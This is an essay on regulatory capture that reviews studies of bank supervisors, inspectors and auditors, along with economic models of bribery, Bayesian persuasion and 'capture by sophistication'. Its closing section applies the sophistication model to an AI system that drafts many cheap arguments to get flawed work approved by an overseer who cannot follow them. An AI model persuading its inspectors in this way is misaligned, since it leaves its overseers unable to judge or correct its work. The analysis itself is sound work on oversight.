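American banking law provides such a test. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that neither the banks nor the examiners choose. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare the ratings each supervisor gave the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, although both were applying the same rules. State supervisors also tended to reverse some of the downgrades when their next turn came. Their leniency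 was associated with higher rates of bank failure.

This design rules out the possibility that the lenient supervisors were examining better banks. It also makes their leniency hard to attribute to the banks' arguments, unless the banks saved their best arguments for state supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues also looked for signs of a revolving door and found no support for it. They found instead that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources.

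A state examiner who worries that a downgrade will stop a bank lending to local firms may have absorbed the bank's outlook, or she may be doing what the state's voters would want. The ratings would look the same in either case. Some material interest also remains, because state agencies depend largely on fees from the banks they supervise. An agency may want to keep those fees even if none of its examiners wants a job at a bank. The comparison is between two agencies, so it can't show how much knowing the bankers changed any examiner.

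George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah addressed that question more directly in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017). They studied whether medical device factories inspected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later had products recalled. The risk of a recall was higher after an investigator's second visit to the same factory than after the first, and higher again after the third.

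Recalls are a useful measure here because they don't depend on the investigator's opinion. They rose as the same investigator returned to a factory, so familiarity seems to have made the inspections worse. If she had agreed with the managers more often because she understood the factory better, recalls should have fallen. Friendship or trust may be the reason, but she could also have become bored, kept checking the same places, or grown more hopeful of a job at the plant. And because this wasn't an experiment, factories that already had problems may have been more likely to get the same investigator again.

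### Supervisors who say "we"

Neither comparison shows what the overseers thought of the people they inspected. In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tried to find out with an anonymous survey of everyone responsible for financial supervision at the Dutch central bank and at the AFM, which polices how Dutch financial firms behave. They analysed 254 replies. The supervisors rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 7, for example that criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult, or that they usually said "we" when talking about it. The average score was 3.2, slightly on the side of disagreement.

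Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified slightly more with the industry. Six extra years were associated with a little under a fifth of a point more on the identification scale. Each extra point of identification was associated with a job performance score about a tenth of a point lower on a seven-point scale. But among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession, identifying with the industry had no clear effect on performance.

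The study's weak point is its measure of performance. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan couldn't match replies to anyone's record, so they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them. The average answer was high, at 6.1 out of 7. The questions also covered general competence, such as completing assigned duties, rather than leniency towards banks. A supervisor who shares the bankers' view could therefore expect excellent marks from a boss who shares it too.

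The negative effect also depends on comparing supervisors who are equally attached to their own profession. Without that adjustment, identification with the financial sector had almost no correlation with performance (−0.05, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, which was associated with better performance, so the two roughly cancelled out. The adjustment is reasonable, but a finding that depends on it is fragile support for a theory of capture.

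The survey isn't clear about familiarity either. Veltrop and de Haan write that time spent as a supervisor doesn't affect how far people identify with the industry, but in their regression, longer-serving supervisors identified with it slightly more, by a margin unlikely to be chance. These supervisors might have grown closer to the banks over the years, or colleagues who disliked bankers might have left.

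Veltrop and colleagues later measured leniency itself, combining an experiment with a survey of supervisors at two Dutch agencies. They report that identification with the financial sector leads to lenient supervision, and that earlier work in finance makes supervisors more lenient by making them identify with the sector. This effect was again weaker among those with a strong professional identity. By measuring leniency, the study fills the largest gap in the 2014 survey and provides the most direct support so far for Kwak's claim about identity.

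The 2014 survey doesn't show that the lenient supervisors were wrong. A former banker may overlook a breach because she has seen many like it and knows it is harmless. She may also want to return to banking. The survey asked supervisors how long they had worked in finance but not whether they hoped to go back, so its results can't separate identification with the industry from ambition. The same problem affects an older finding that Veltrop and de Haan cite, from a study of the Federal Communications Commission between 1955 and 1974. Commissioners who had worked in the industry supported it more throughout their time as regulators. They may have identified with it, or presidents who wanted a friendly commission may have appointed people from the industry because they expected their support.

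Money is harder to rule out as an influence on auditors, because the companies whose accounts they check also pay them. Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer surveyed practising auditors for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (2007). Those who identified more with a client were more willing to accept its preferred accounting treatment. Auditors with more experience, or a stronger attachment to their profession, were less willing. All of them worked for firms that depended on clients' fees, so that dependence can't explain why some gave way more readily than others. Money could still explain part of the difference if auditors identify most with the clients who matter most to their careers.

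The Dutch and American researchers studied different jobs and got similar results about professional identity, which makes it less likely that either result is a fluke. But both relied largely on self-reports, and an overseer who has adopted a client's view of the world may not notice.

Another limit of comparing overseers with one another is that it can detect a bias only if some of them have more of it than others. If every supervisor in the country had shared the bankers' view of mortgages before 2008, rotating them would not have changed the ratings, and the bias would not have made agencies disagree. Only evidence independent of the supervisors' opinions, such as a recall or a bank failure, could have exposed the mistake. Even then, it would have been hard to tell whether they had adopted it from the bankers or made it independently.

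## Why do the remedies for bribery fail against persuasion?

Economists have a well-developed remedy for bribery, which is to pay the supervisor more for reporting a fault than the agent would pay her to hide it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), Jean Tirole examined what happens when a supervisor and an agent can make a deal that the principal can't see. The agent makes the supervisor a side payment, a hidden transfer in return for a favourable report.

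Tirole points out that without side payments, a flat salary is enough to keep a supervisor honest, because she earns the same whatever she reports and has no reason to lie. In his example of what side payments can do, a production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample of a worker's output, and the employer would like to pay the worker less when there are many. But the engineer can always report fewer than she found, so she and the worker choose the report that brings them the most money and split the proceeds. Her count is then worth nothing to the employer, who would do better not to hire her.

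*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, final version 1991) presents a later model that limits how a supervisor can lie. The agent is a monopoly that knows whether its costs are naturally low or high. The supervisor is an agency that looks for proof of this, and the principal is Congress, which relies on the agency's report. The agency can hide proof by claiming that its search failed, but it can't forge proof, so if it finds none, it can only say so.

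Only a low-cost firm benefits when the agency keeps quiet. As long as Congress doesn't know the firm's true costs, the firm can pose as a high-cost one and collect payment for effort it doesn't need to make.

### The price of silence

The surveyor from earlier can stand in for the agency. She has measured the builder's beam and knows it is too small. To invent some numbers, say that he saves 100 if she keeps quiet, so he will spend at most 100 on her silence. Some of that is wasted. He has to disguise the payment, both of them risk prosecution, and an expensive dinner is worth less to her than it costs him. If 60% of what he spends reaches her, the best bribe he can offer is worth 60. The couple can therefore protect themselves by promising her 60 for producing evidence of a fault. (At exactly 60 she doesn't care either way, and economists assume that she then tells the truth. A nervous couple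 could pay 61.)

In general, if the agent gains G from silence and a share k of any bribe reaches the supervisor, the reward R for evidence must be at least kG. Laffont and Tirole treat the part that is lost as an extra cost, so the firm spends $(1 + λ) to give the agency $1. Then k = 1/(1 + λ), and a 60% share corresponds to λ = 2/3.

The principal can also make the overseer's silence less valuable. In the model, Congress does this by giving high-cost firms weaker incentives to cut their costs. That wastes some money, but a low-cost firm then gains less by posing as a high-cost one. If the couple could reduce the builder's gain from 100 to 50, a reward of 30 would be enough.

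Nobody pays a bribe in the model's solution, because the reward makes bribery pointless. Laffont and Tirole therefore think that attempts at capture are only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the larger part is the rules organisations adopt to prevent them.

Since the agency can only hide proof, a bribe can only keep Congress uninformed. Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. In one version of the model, environmentalists have influence because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output, which means less pollution. The product's consumers want higher output, so they gain nothing by paying the agency to stay silent. Arguments can work in either direction, since a builder can talk a surveyor out of reporting a fault and a rival builder can talk her into reporting one.

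### A supervisor with nothing to report

The reward works against bribery because the surveyor knows she has evidence and can compare what each side will give her for it. If the builder persuades her that the smaller beam is safe, she no longer thinks she has anything to sell. In the model's terms, she has gone from having proof to having found nothing, and she honestly reports that she found nothing. Raising the reward to 600 wouldn't change her mind, because she doesn't believe she has earned it.

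The couple could try paying for the measurement instead of her opinion, by promising 60 for any beam that differs from the drawings. She would then report the measurement even if the builder had convinced her that the difference was harmless. This is an improvement, but it works only for faults the couple can describe in advance. They would also have to decide for themselves whether a beam of 203 millimetres is dangerous, which is what they hired her to do.

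More often, a reward depends on someone else confirming the fault later. Its value to the surveyor is then the amount multiplied by her confidence that the fault is real. A reward of 60 is worth 54 to her if she is 90% sure, but only 3 once the builder has persuaded her that the chance is 5%. If it would take 10 to make up for the time and unpleasantness of reporting, she will now keep quiet. The couple would have to offer more than 200 to change that, and she would then have reason to report every beam she thought had a one-in-twenty chance of being faulty. Most of those reports would be false alarms. A fine for passing a bad beam also deters her less, because she doesn't expect to pay it.

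Rewards still have a use, because they might make inspectors look harder for faults. Laffont and Tirole leave this out by treating the agency's chance of finding proof as fixed. Suppose a proper check of a beam costs the surveyor 5 and always reveals any fault, and she thinks one beam in five has one. The reward of 60 is worth 12 to her on average, so she does the check. She probably also becomes harder for the builder to persuade, since agreeing with him would now cost her money.

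He can get round this by convincing the surveyor, before she looks, that only one in twenty of his beams is faulty. She then values the check at 3 and skips it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) studies the same move made with a bribe, where the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring before she has found anything. It shows that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Quick checks should help against persuasion too, because even a surveyor who expects to find nothing may do one that takes five minutes.

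Reducing the agent's stake also helps a little, because a builder with less to gain has less reason to argue. But arguing may take so little effort that even a small stake could make it worthwhile. Another remedy, from Tirole's theory, is to keep relationships short. He argues that long ones help supervisors and agents enforce their secret deals, and that this explains why organisations use consultants and rotate civil servants between posts. Short relationships leave a builder and an inspector less time to trade favours, but he can still make his argument to each new inspector.

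### Could she just listen carefully?

So far the surveyor has been too easily convinced. A perfectly rational inspector would seem to have nothing to fear from listening, because she can always ignore what she hears. Economists have tested this idea in models that give the persuader different powers.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models in which an informed party can withhold the truth but can't lie. Suppose every builder has a certificate scoring his beam's strength from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and can either show it or withhold it. If the surveyor assumed that a beam without a certificate was average, at 50, every builder with a higher score would show his. The remaining beams would then average 25, so builders who scored between 25 and 50 would want to show theirs too. The same reasoning applies again at 25, and so on down, until only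 the builder with the lowest score has nothing to gain by showing his certificate.

Economists call this unravelling. It works even if the surveyor doesn't understand steel, as long as she assumes the worst about anything the builder doesn't show her. But she must know that he has a certificate, that he loses nothing by showing it, that he can't forge it, and which conclusion he wants her to reach. If some honest builders lose their certificates, a bad builder can claim that he lost his. An examiner who gets trading records from Bernard Madoff himself can't rely on this reasoning, however suspicious she is of gaps.

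Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, models an informed party who secretly chooses what to find out and has limited ability to misreport it. The listener is still as sceptical as possible, and she learns everything he has discovered, but not what he deliberately avoided discovering.

A listener can't always rely on rival parties to expose each other's omissions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that a decision-maker who reasons strategically, and who knows which facts matter and what each party wants, may not need rivals at all. For one who lacks that skill or knowledge, competition isn't generally enough, although it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, two builders who both want small beams approved won't correct each other, because they share the same interest.

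Hearing from an additional party can leave a listener worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows this for parties who can prove what they know but must spend money or effort to do so. Under some conditions, each party discloses less when others disclose more.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Unravelling protects a listener from someone who hides results he already has, but that person may also be able to choose what evidence is produced. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without further evidence, she acquits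 everybody and is right 70% of the time.

The prosecutor now chooses an investigation and has to report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants, but he can get 60 by choosing a less accurate one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly works out that the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts. (She is indifferent at 50%, so a cautious prosecutor would incriminate slightly fewer innocent people.) The other 40 defendants go free.

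The prosecutor has persuaded a perfectly rational judge to convict 60% of defendants, although both know that only 30% are guilty. Of every 100 defendants, the judge correctly convicts 30 who are guilty and correctly acquits 40 who are innocent. She would also be right about 70 if she ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, so by her own standard, listening to him has neither harmed nor helped her.

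The people she works for might disagree. Before, 30 guilty people went free, and now 30 innocent people are in prison. If the public thinks that is worse, it is worse off because she listened, even though her error rate hasn't changed. A more cautious judge reduces the prosecutor's advantage but doesn't end it. If she insisted on being 90% sure, he could use a stricter test that incriminated the 30 guilty defendants and three innocent ones, and she would convict 33 people instead of nobody. Robertson studied a judge who dreads a wrongful conviction and found that the prosecutor benefits even when this dread is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it.

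The prosecutor also depends on the judge's trust that he reports honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes that assumption. In its example, a political leader sometimes dictates a central bank's report, and the firm reading it can't tell whether he has. If the prosecutor secretly changed the results for four of the 40 people his test had cleared, there would be 64 incriminating results for 30 guilty defendants. A judge who expected this would put the chance of guilt at 47% and acquit everyone, so the prosecutor would lose all the convictions he could have won by reporting honestly.

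According to a review by Kamenica (2019), this research assumes that listeners understand how the information was generated and respond to it rationally. Such a listener doesn't lose on average, by her own standard, because she allows for the persuader's choice of evidence. She can lose if she stops making that allowance. If the judge mistook the prosecutor's test for a perfect one, she would still convict 60 people, but she would think every verdict was right. She would also convict all 100 if he switched to a test that incriminated everyone.

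### Known facts, new interpretation

A persuader who controls none of the facts may still be able to tell the listener what they mean. Mathematically, this is close to choosing which facts to show. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard? (2024)* treats selecting information to show someone, such as which letters of recommendation a candidate should send when only three are allowed, as equivalent to finding a model that frames information everyone already has.

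*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a persuader who frames the known facts by offering a model, meaning an account of how likely those facts would be if various things were true. The listener finds a model more convincing the better it explains the facts, given her prior beliefs. She doesn't consider whether the persuader made up the model after seeing the facts.

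Suppose a bank examiner sees three bad years followed by three good ones, and each year's result was in fact a coin toss. This exact record then had a 1 in 64 chance, the same as any other sequence of six years. The bank's chief executive says that a new head of lending arrived after the third year. According to him, the earlier years were bound to be bad, and the later ones were bound to be good if she was competent and bad if she wasn't. The examiner had thought she was as likely to be competent as not, so this story gives the record a probability of one half, 32 times higher than the truth does. The story also implies that she is certainly competent, although the record contains no information about her.

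The executive can't make the examiner believe just anything. By Bayes' rule, the probability of competence after hearing the story is

prior × P(record if competent) ÷ P(record),

where the story supplies both probabilities of the record. Because P(record if competent) can't exceed 1, the new belief can't exceed the prior divided by the story's fit. A story in which the bank was always going to have this record, whoever ran its lending, would fit perfectly and leave the examiner's belief where it started. To raise a belief from 10% to 90%, a story can't give the record a probability above one in nine. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call attention to this trade-off, in which models that fit better move beliefs less.

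Hearing the true explanation as well as the executive's may not protect the examiner. Schwartzstein and Sunderam explain that a listener who has the true model can be most misled when it fits badly, for instance because much of the data is random. An honest colleague who tells her that the six years were luck has a less satisfying explanation than the executive, whose story fits poorly, at 1 in 9, but still better than luck, at 1 in 64.

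In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the listener into two parts. The information component is what she would gain by replacing her initial model with the true one. The framing component is the effect of then using the persuader's model instead of the true one. On average this can't help her, because no model leads to better decisions than the true one. Persuasion leaves her worse off if the framing harms her more than the true model would have helped. An examiner who knows nothing about lending may therefore benefit even from a slanted explanation, while one whose own view was nearly right has little to gain and could end up much worse off.

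In this model, rival persuaders don't reliably bring her to the truth. Each has an incentive to offer a story that fits the record better than the other's, and stories that fit very well hardly move beliefs. She tends to end up close to her original beliefs. That is better than being wrongly certain about the head of lending, but she misses most of what the record could have taught her.

A persuader with several listeners does better if he can tell each one a different story in private. A story that convinces one examiner may not fit another's prior beliefs, and the examiners can't compare what they were told. Aina goes further by letting a persuader offer several interpretations before he knows what the listener will observe. A builder could tell the surveyor in advance that a heavy beam shows his high standards and a light one shows his efficient design, so that she has a flattering explanation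 for whatever she measures.

### When persuasion changes what she wants

The listeners in all these models know what they want, and persuasion affects only their beliefs. In Tai's model, the industry changes the regulator's preferences instead.

The judge isn't Tai's example, but she can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that after years in the prosecutor's company, she minds wrongful convictions less and will now convict anyone who is at least 30% likely to be guilty. She convicts all 100 defendants without any investigation. By her old standard she is right 30% of the time instead of 70%, yet she has made no mistake about the evidence that a fact-checker could correct.

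Tai weighs such harm against the extra information the industry produces. Listening hurts the public when the shift in the regulator's preferences does more damage than the information does good. Tai therefore doesn't think the principal should always choose a regulator who shares its preferences and can't be captured. In *The Benefits of Capture*, Reiss (2012) makes a similar case without a formal model, arguing that industry usually has information nobody else has and has more incentive to give it to a friendly regulator. She thinks calling every close relationship "capture" hides this benefit.

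The remedy for bribery can also work when an overseer's preferences have changed. Laffont and Tirole count personal relationships among the ways a firm can influence officials. If the surveyor has grown so fond of the builder that each pound he gains is worth 60 pence to her, his saving of £100 is worth £60 to her, the same as the best bribe. A reward of £60 is again enough to get her to report the beam, because she still knows that it is too small and that she would lose the reward by hiding the problem. The reward won't be enough if he has also convinced her that the beam is safe.

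## What happens when the inspector cannot follow the argument?

The surveyor who signs forty pages of software output doesn't understand what she is signing, whereas the judge facing the prosecutor and the examiner listening to the chief executive understand what they hear. Economists have a model of her situation that grew out of an argument about banks.

The phrase "regulatory capture by sophistication" comes from the German economist Martin Hellwig. In *Capital Regulation after the Crisis* (2010), he applied it to the supervisors who let banks set capital with their own risk models. He thinks the banks' techniques impressed the supervisors so much that they lost sight of a conflict of interest. However good a bank's statistics are, its managers want to run it with as little capital as they can. Hellwig had raised this conflict on a panel in the mid-1990s, and writes that the supervisors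 and bankers there either overlooked it or "poopooed" it.

*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) turned the phrase into a formal model but changed the cause. The regulator in the model knows that the bank wants lighter rules and always allows for this when she weighs its arguments. She still lets off banks that she shouldn't, because she can't follow some of the arguments and doesn't want anyone to know.

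### Arguments as balls in an urn

In the model, a bank is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. Bad banks get into financial distress more often, so the regulator wants to tighten the rules only on them. Tighter rules cost a bank an amount κ, so every bank tries to talk the regulator out of them.

Hakenes and Schnabel represent each bank by an urn of green balls, which are arguments against tighter rules, and red balls, which are arguments for them. A ball could stand for an academic study or a stress test. The share of green balls equals the bank's chance of staying out of distress, so a good bank has more of them. The bank draws a ball at random, looks at it, and either shows it to the regulator or puts it back and draws again. A bad bank can also find a green ball, but it usually has to draw more times.

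Each draw costs the bank an amount c, which varies from bank to bank. The regulator knows only the distribution of c, which is exponential with mean χ, so most banks pay less than χ and a few pay much more.

Every ball also has a complexity k between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The bank has sophistication S and can see a ball's colour only if k is no higher than S, so harder balls are useless to it. A strong regulator can see the colour of every ball, while a weak one can see it only if k is no higher than L, which is lower than S.

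The regulator rejects any argument less complex than a minimum, k0. A higher k0 leaves fewer acceptable balls in the urn, so the bank has to draw more often, which burdens a bad bank more than a good one. The regulator sets the minimum for this reason, not because harder arguments are better. If pG is a good bank's share of green balls, each of its draws produces an acceptable argument with probability pG(S − k0). A good bank therefore expects to spend c ÷ (pG(S − k0)) before it finds one, and it won't start unless that amount is less than κ.

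From this, the regulator can work out what share of each kind of bank will turn up with an acceptable argument:

good banks: g = 1 − e^(−pG(S − k0)κ/χ)

bad banks: b = 1 − e^(−pB(S − k0)κ/χ)

If she started with a belief φ0 that the bank is good, then after seeing an acceptable argument she believes it with probability

φ1 = φ0g ÷ (φ0g + (1 − φ0)b).

This formula doesn't include the argument's content. The inspector knows that any bank can produce a green ball if it keeps drawing, so she learns only that this bank found it worth the effort.

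### A strong regulator's verdicts

In the paper's example, half of all banks are good. Good banks fall into distress with probability 0.2 and bad banks with probability 0.8. Tighter rules cost society 4.4, and a crisis at a bank the regulator has left alone costs 10. If a bank is 60% likely to be good, its chance of distress is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, so leaving it alone costs an average of 0.44 × 10 = 4.4, the same as tighter rules. The regulator therefore needs to be at least 60% sure that a bank is good before she leaves it alone. The bank's sophistication is 0.7, the average cost of a draw is 1, and the bank has 20 at stake.

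If the inspector accepted every argument a bank could make, nearly all the bad banks would find one, so hearing an argument would raise her belief that the bank is good only from 50% to 51.5%. If she accepted only arguments at the limit of the bank's ability, her belief would approach 80%. It reaches 60% when k0 is 0.432.

With that minimum, a good bank gives up only if a draw costs it more than about 4.3, but a bad one gives up if a draw costs it more than about 1.07. Of 50 good banks, 49 produce an acceptable argument, and so do 33 of 50 bad ones. So even a regulator who understands everything lets off two thirds of the bad banks.

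The inspector might like to set a higher standard, but Hakenes and Schnabel assume she can't commit to one. A bank could bring an argument slightly below the standard and point out that a bad bank wouldn't have worked so hard to find it. She would have to agree, and the standard would fall until an argument that met it only just convinced her.

Like the judge who heard the prosecutor, she gains nothing by listening. She tightens the rules on some banks, at a cost of 4.4 each. The ones she lets off are 60% likely to be good, so they also cost 4.4 each on average. Society would pay the same if she regulated every bank without hearing any of them, and it would save whatever the banks spend on arguing. (The example is a poor guide to how much that is. It has a bank losing 20 from rules whose whole social cost, which is supposed to include the bank's loss, is 4.4.)

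Hakenes and Schnabel therefore say that the regulator might do best to commit in advance to hearing no arguments at all. The commitment would have to be binding, because the regulator, in their words, "cannot close his ears". Once an argument has convinced him enough that letting the bank off seems reasonable, he will act on it.

### Admitting it or hiding it

Suppose the regulator is weak and can follow arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. If she cares only about making the right decision, she tells the bank her limit. Arguments above 0.5 are then useless to the bank, just as if its own sophistication were 0.5. She lowers her minimum from 0.432 to 0.232 and accepts arguments up to 0.5, a range as wide as the strong regulator's. The same banks therefore find it worthwhile to argue, and she lets off the same 49 good banks and 33 bad ones, so a weak regulator who is free to admit her limit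 decides as well as a strong one.

The inspector needs a range 0.268 wide, so the calculation works only if she can follow arguments at least up to that level, though she doesn't have to match the bank.

A weak regulator who hides her weakness has to behave exactly as a strong one would, and accept arguments that she can't read. So when the bank draws a red ball with a complexity above 0.5, it can now present it anyway and hope the regulator is weak. In the example half of all regulators are strong, so half the time the regulator recognises the argument as bad and regulates the bank. The other half of the time, the regulator is weak and accepts it.

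Bad banks find this far more attractive because they draw more red balls and so would have to search longer for a green one. Out of 100 banks, about 21 of the 50 bad ones will present the first usable ball they draw, whatever its colour, compared with about 2 of the 50 good ones.

Strong regulators aren't fooled, and their work even gets a little easier. Since some banks now bluff instead of searching properly, a green ball is better evidence than it was, and the minimum falls from 0.432 to 0.327. Weak regulators have to copy that minimum, and they let off almost everyone. The paper gives the minimums, and its formulas also give the number of banks each kind of regulator lets off:

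| Regulator | Good banks let off, of 50 | Bad banks let off, of 50 | Share of good banks among those let off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| Weak, admits it | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| Weak, hides it, S = 0.7 | 50 | 48 | 51% |
| Weak, hides it, S = 0.94 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

In the last row, banks are so sophisticated that the minimum has risen to the weak regulator's limit. She understands none of the arguments she accepts, and the banks she lets off are no better than banks picked at random. Even in the third row, her decisions do harm, with a loss to society of about 4.92 per bank, compared with 4.4 if she had refused to hear anyone.

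By the same formulas, only about 45% of the banks that bring her an argument above 0.5 are good. Her starting estimate was 50%, so an argument she can't follow should make her more suspicious of the bank, but she lets it off anyway.

### What an admission would cost her

Hakenes and Schnabel argue that the inspector stays silent to protect her career, because her next employer will pay her in proportion to how sophisticated it thinks she is. If she ignores a difficult argument and regulates the bank, everyone knows that she couldn't follow it, because a more capable inspector would have either accepted the argument or shown what was wrong with it. She could pretend to have found a flaw, but she would usually be wrong, since about three quarters of the arguments she can't follow are sound.

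If the inspector accepts the argument anyway, however, she reveals very little about her ability. An employer who initially thought she was 50% likely to be strong would lower that estimate to about 48% if the bank survives and about 43% if it fails. A failure hardly damages her because strong regulators also let off many bad banks. If she admitted that she couldn't follow the argument, the estimate would fall to zero.

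Not every regulator in the paper's model behaves like this. Some weak regulators own up when the value of reputation is below a certain threshold. But the calculation shows why concern for reputation, which ought to make an official careful, can make her careless about what she is supposed to check.

Unlike the surveyor whom the builder persuaded, the weak regulator knows she didn't follow the argument, so rewarding her for admitting it might work.

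This counts as capture without payment if "payment" means payment from the bank, which gives the inspector nothing and promises her nothing. She is protecting her own income, but the same effect can occur even if her employer has no interest in the bank.

At the end of the 2013 abstract, Schnabel and Hakenes blame capture on the sophistication of banks. In the 2014 version, which CEPR, a European network of economists, issued under the same title, they blame the combination of sophistication and regulators' concern for their reputation (Schnabel and Hakenes, 2014). That fits their results better, because sophistication does no harm in their model when the regulator can admit her limits. They also replaced "career concerns" with "reputational concerns", a term that covers more people. An inspector a year from retirement may not care what the next employer thinks, but she may still hate to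 look stupid in front of a banker.

### Evidence from electricity regulators

Hakenes and Schnabel don't test their model on real regulators. The nearest evidence concerns reputation alone, and comes from American electricity prices. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to do a good job but also wants to look able to her peers or future employers. The firm she regulates knows its own costs and can see when she has made a mistake. It threatens to publicise her mistakes if she has been tough on it, and keeps quiet if she has been generous. Able regulators seldom make mistakes, so the threat doesn't bother them, but less able ones start to favour generous decisions because nobody will draw attention to those.

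Leaver compared the state commissions that regulate private electricity companies. When a company's costs fall, the commission is supposed to review its prices, which the company would prefer to avoid. If bribery keeps commissioners from opening reviews, those with longer terms should open fewer, because it is cheaper for a company to bribe someone who will stay. If commissioners avoid reviews because they worry about their reputations, those with longer terms should open more, because their next job is further away.

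Extending a term from five years to six was associated with a review being about 12 percentage points more likely where operating costs were lowest, and with no change where they were highest. The extra year was also associated with household prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, a difference of roughly $7 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

This gives some support to the idea that worried officials are lenient, and it fits poorly with Tirole's advice to keep relationships short. But the evidence compares commissions with terms of different lengths. It doesn't show that the less able commissioners were the lenient ones, or that any of them had failed to understand a company's case. The models also differ slightly, because Leaver's regulator fears that someone will expose a wrong decision, while the weak regulator in the sophistication model fears that someone will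 notice she can't follow the argument.

### How much depends on the assumptions

One assumption in Hakenes and Schnabel's basic model looks harmless but matters a great deal. Every regulator in that model understands everything, and all the arguments a bank can make are equivalent because they cost the same to find. Hakenes and Schnabel therefore assume, "without loss of generality", that the regulator accepts the hardest ones. She could equally well accept the simplest, from 0 up to 0.268, and the same banks would get through.

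They keep this assumption when they introduce weak regulators, but it is no longer harmless there. If strong regulators accepted only arguments below 0.268, a weak regulator with a limit of 0.5 would understand every one of them. No bank could bluff her, and she would have nothing to hide. Capture in the model seems to depend on a convention that serious arguments are difficult. Banking supervision may well work that way, but the model assumes the convention without explaining it.

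The model also limits the regulator to considering one argument, a restriction that Hakenes and Schnabel adopt to keep the mathematics manageable. If she could ask for two, each bank would have to search twice, and she could accept a range twice as wide. Two arguments above 0.164 would separate good banks from bad ones as well as a single argument above 0.432. The model also leaves out questions, and a real inspector might discover a bluff by asking the banker to explain part of the argument.

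The model also assumes that everyone can see how sophisticated the bank is and how complex each argument is. The regulator needs to know the bank's sophistication, S, to set her minimum, which has to rise one for one with it. Suppose she believes S is 0.7 when it is really 0.9, and accepts anything above 0.432. About 42 of the 50 bad banks then get through, instead of 33. In the model, she would notice her mistake as soon as a bank brought an argument with complexity above 0.7. A real regulator might miss it, because someone who can't follow an argument will struggle to tell whether it is brilliant, badly written or nonsense.

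Banks in the model always understand their own arguments, but Hellwig, like Buiter, gives reasons to doubt that real banks did. Many banks' risk models relied on short runs of data from markets that kept changing, and did not account for the danger that a firm which had insured many banks against mortgage losses would be unable to pay them all at once. The Swiss bank UBS had equity of 40 billion francs, 2.5% of its balance sheet, and lost more than that on investments tied to subprime mortgages. Bankers may also have believed some of the bad arguments that regulators accepted.

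Finally, the model holds S fixed, but a bank can try to raise it. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2019), an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, argues that firms have an incentive to take up ever more complex activities to stay better informed than their supervisors. New rules then have to be more complex too. The report cites the sophistication model to support its warning that supervisors may rely too heavily on the industry's experts. Schnabel is one of the report's four authors, so it doesn't independently confirm the model.

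### When arguments cost almost nothing

Suppose an AI system is defending its own work. It can draft a hundred explanations, discard the ones that look weak and show the inspector the best, all for very little money. In the model, this means a low χ.

Hakenes and Schnabel say that cheaper arguments contain less information and raise the minimum complexity, but they don't work out an example. If χ falls from 1 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, their basic formula gives a minimum complexity, k0, of about 0.673, which is above the weak regulator's limit of 0.5. She can now no longer follow any argument complex enough to convince a strong regulator.

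That formula assumes that all regulators are strong. If half of them are weak and hide it, the minimum complexity drops slightly, to about 0.657. (This result requires a small change to the paper's equations, which assume that weak regulators understand at least some acceptable arguments. A bluff must now reach the minimum complexity too.) The weak regulator does as badly as in the last row of the table, letting off practically every bad bank. The average cost of an argument need only fall below about 0.46, a little under half of what it was, for the minimum to pass 0.5 and this to happen.

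A higher stake would have the same effect, because only the ratio of κ to χ matters. An inspected party that gains ten times as much from approval is as hard to screen as one whose arguments take a tenth of the resources to produce.

A strong regulator is no worse off when arguments become easier to produce, provided she knows they have. If an argument takes a tenth as much effort, she accepts a range one tenth as wide. A good bank then needs about 47 draws instead of five to find an acceptable argument, a bad one needs 187 instead of 19, and the same 33 bad banks get through. But if she kept accepting everything above 0.432, as she did when arguments took more effort, nearly all the bad banks would find an acceptable one. An inspector who learned her trade by reading reports that took a team a month to write could easily make this mistake with a report that took a machine a minute.

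Even so, the model may be too optimistic about AI systems, because it assumes that arguments depend on the facts. A bad bank has fewer green balls in its urn, and it can't pass off a red ball as green to a regulator who can see the colour. If an AI system could argue as convincingly for flawed work as for sound work, and just as easily, no minimum would separate the two, and a sensible inspector would learn nothing from its arguments.

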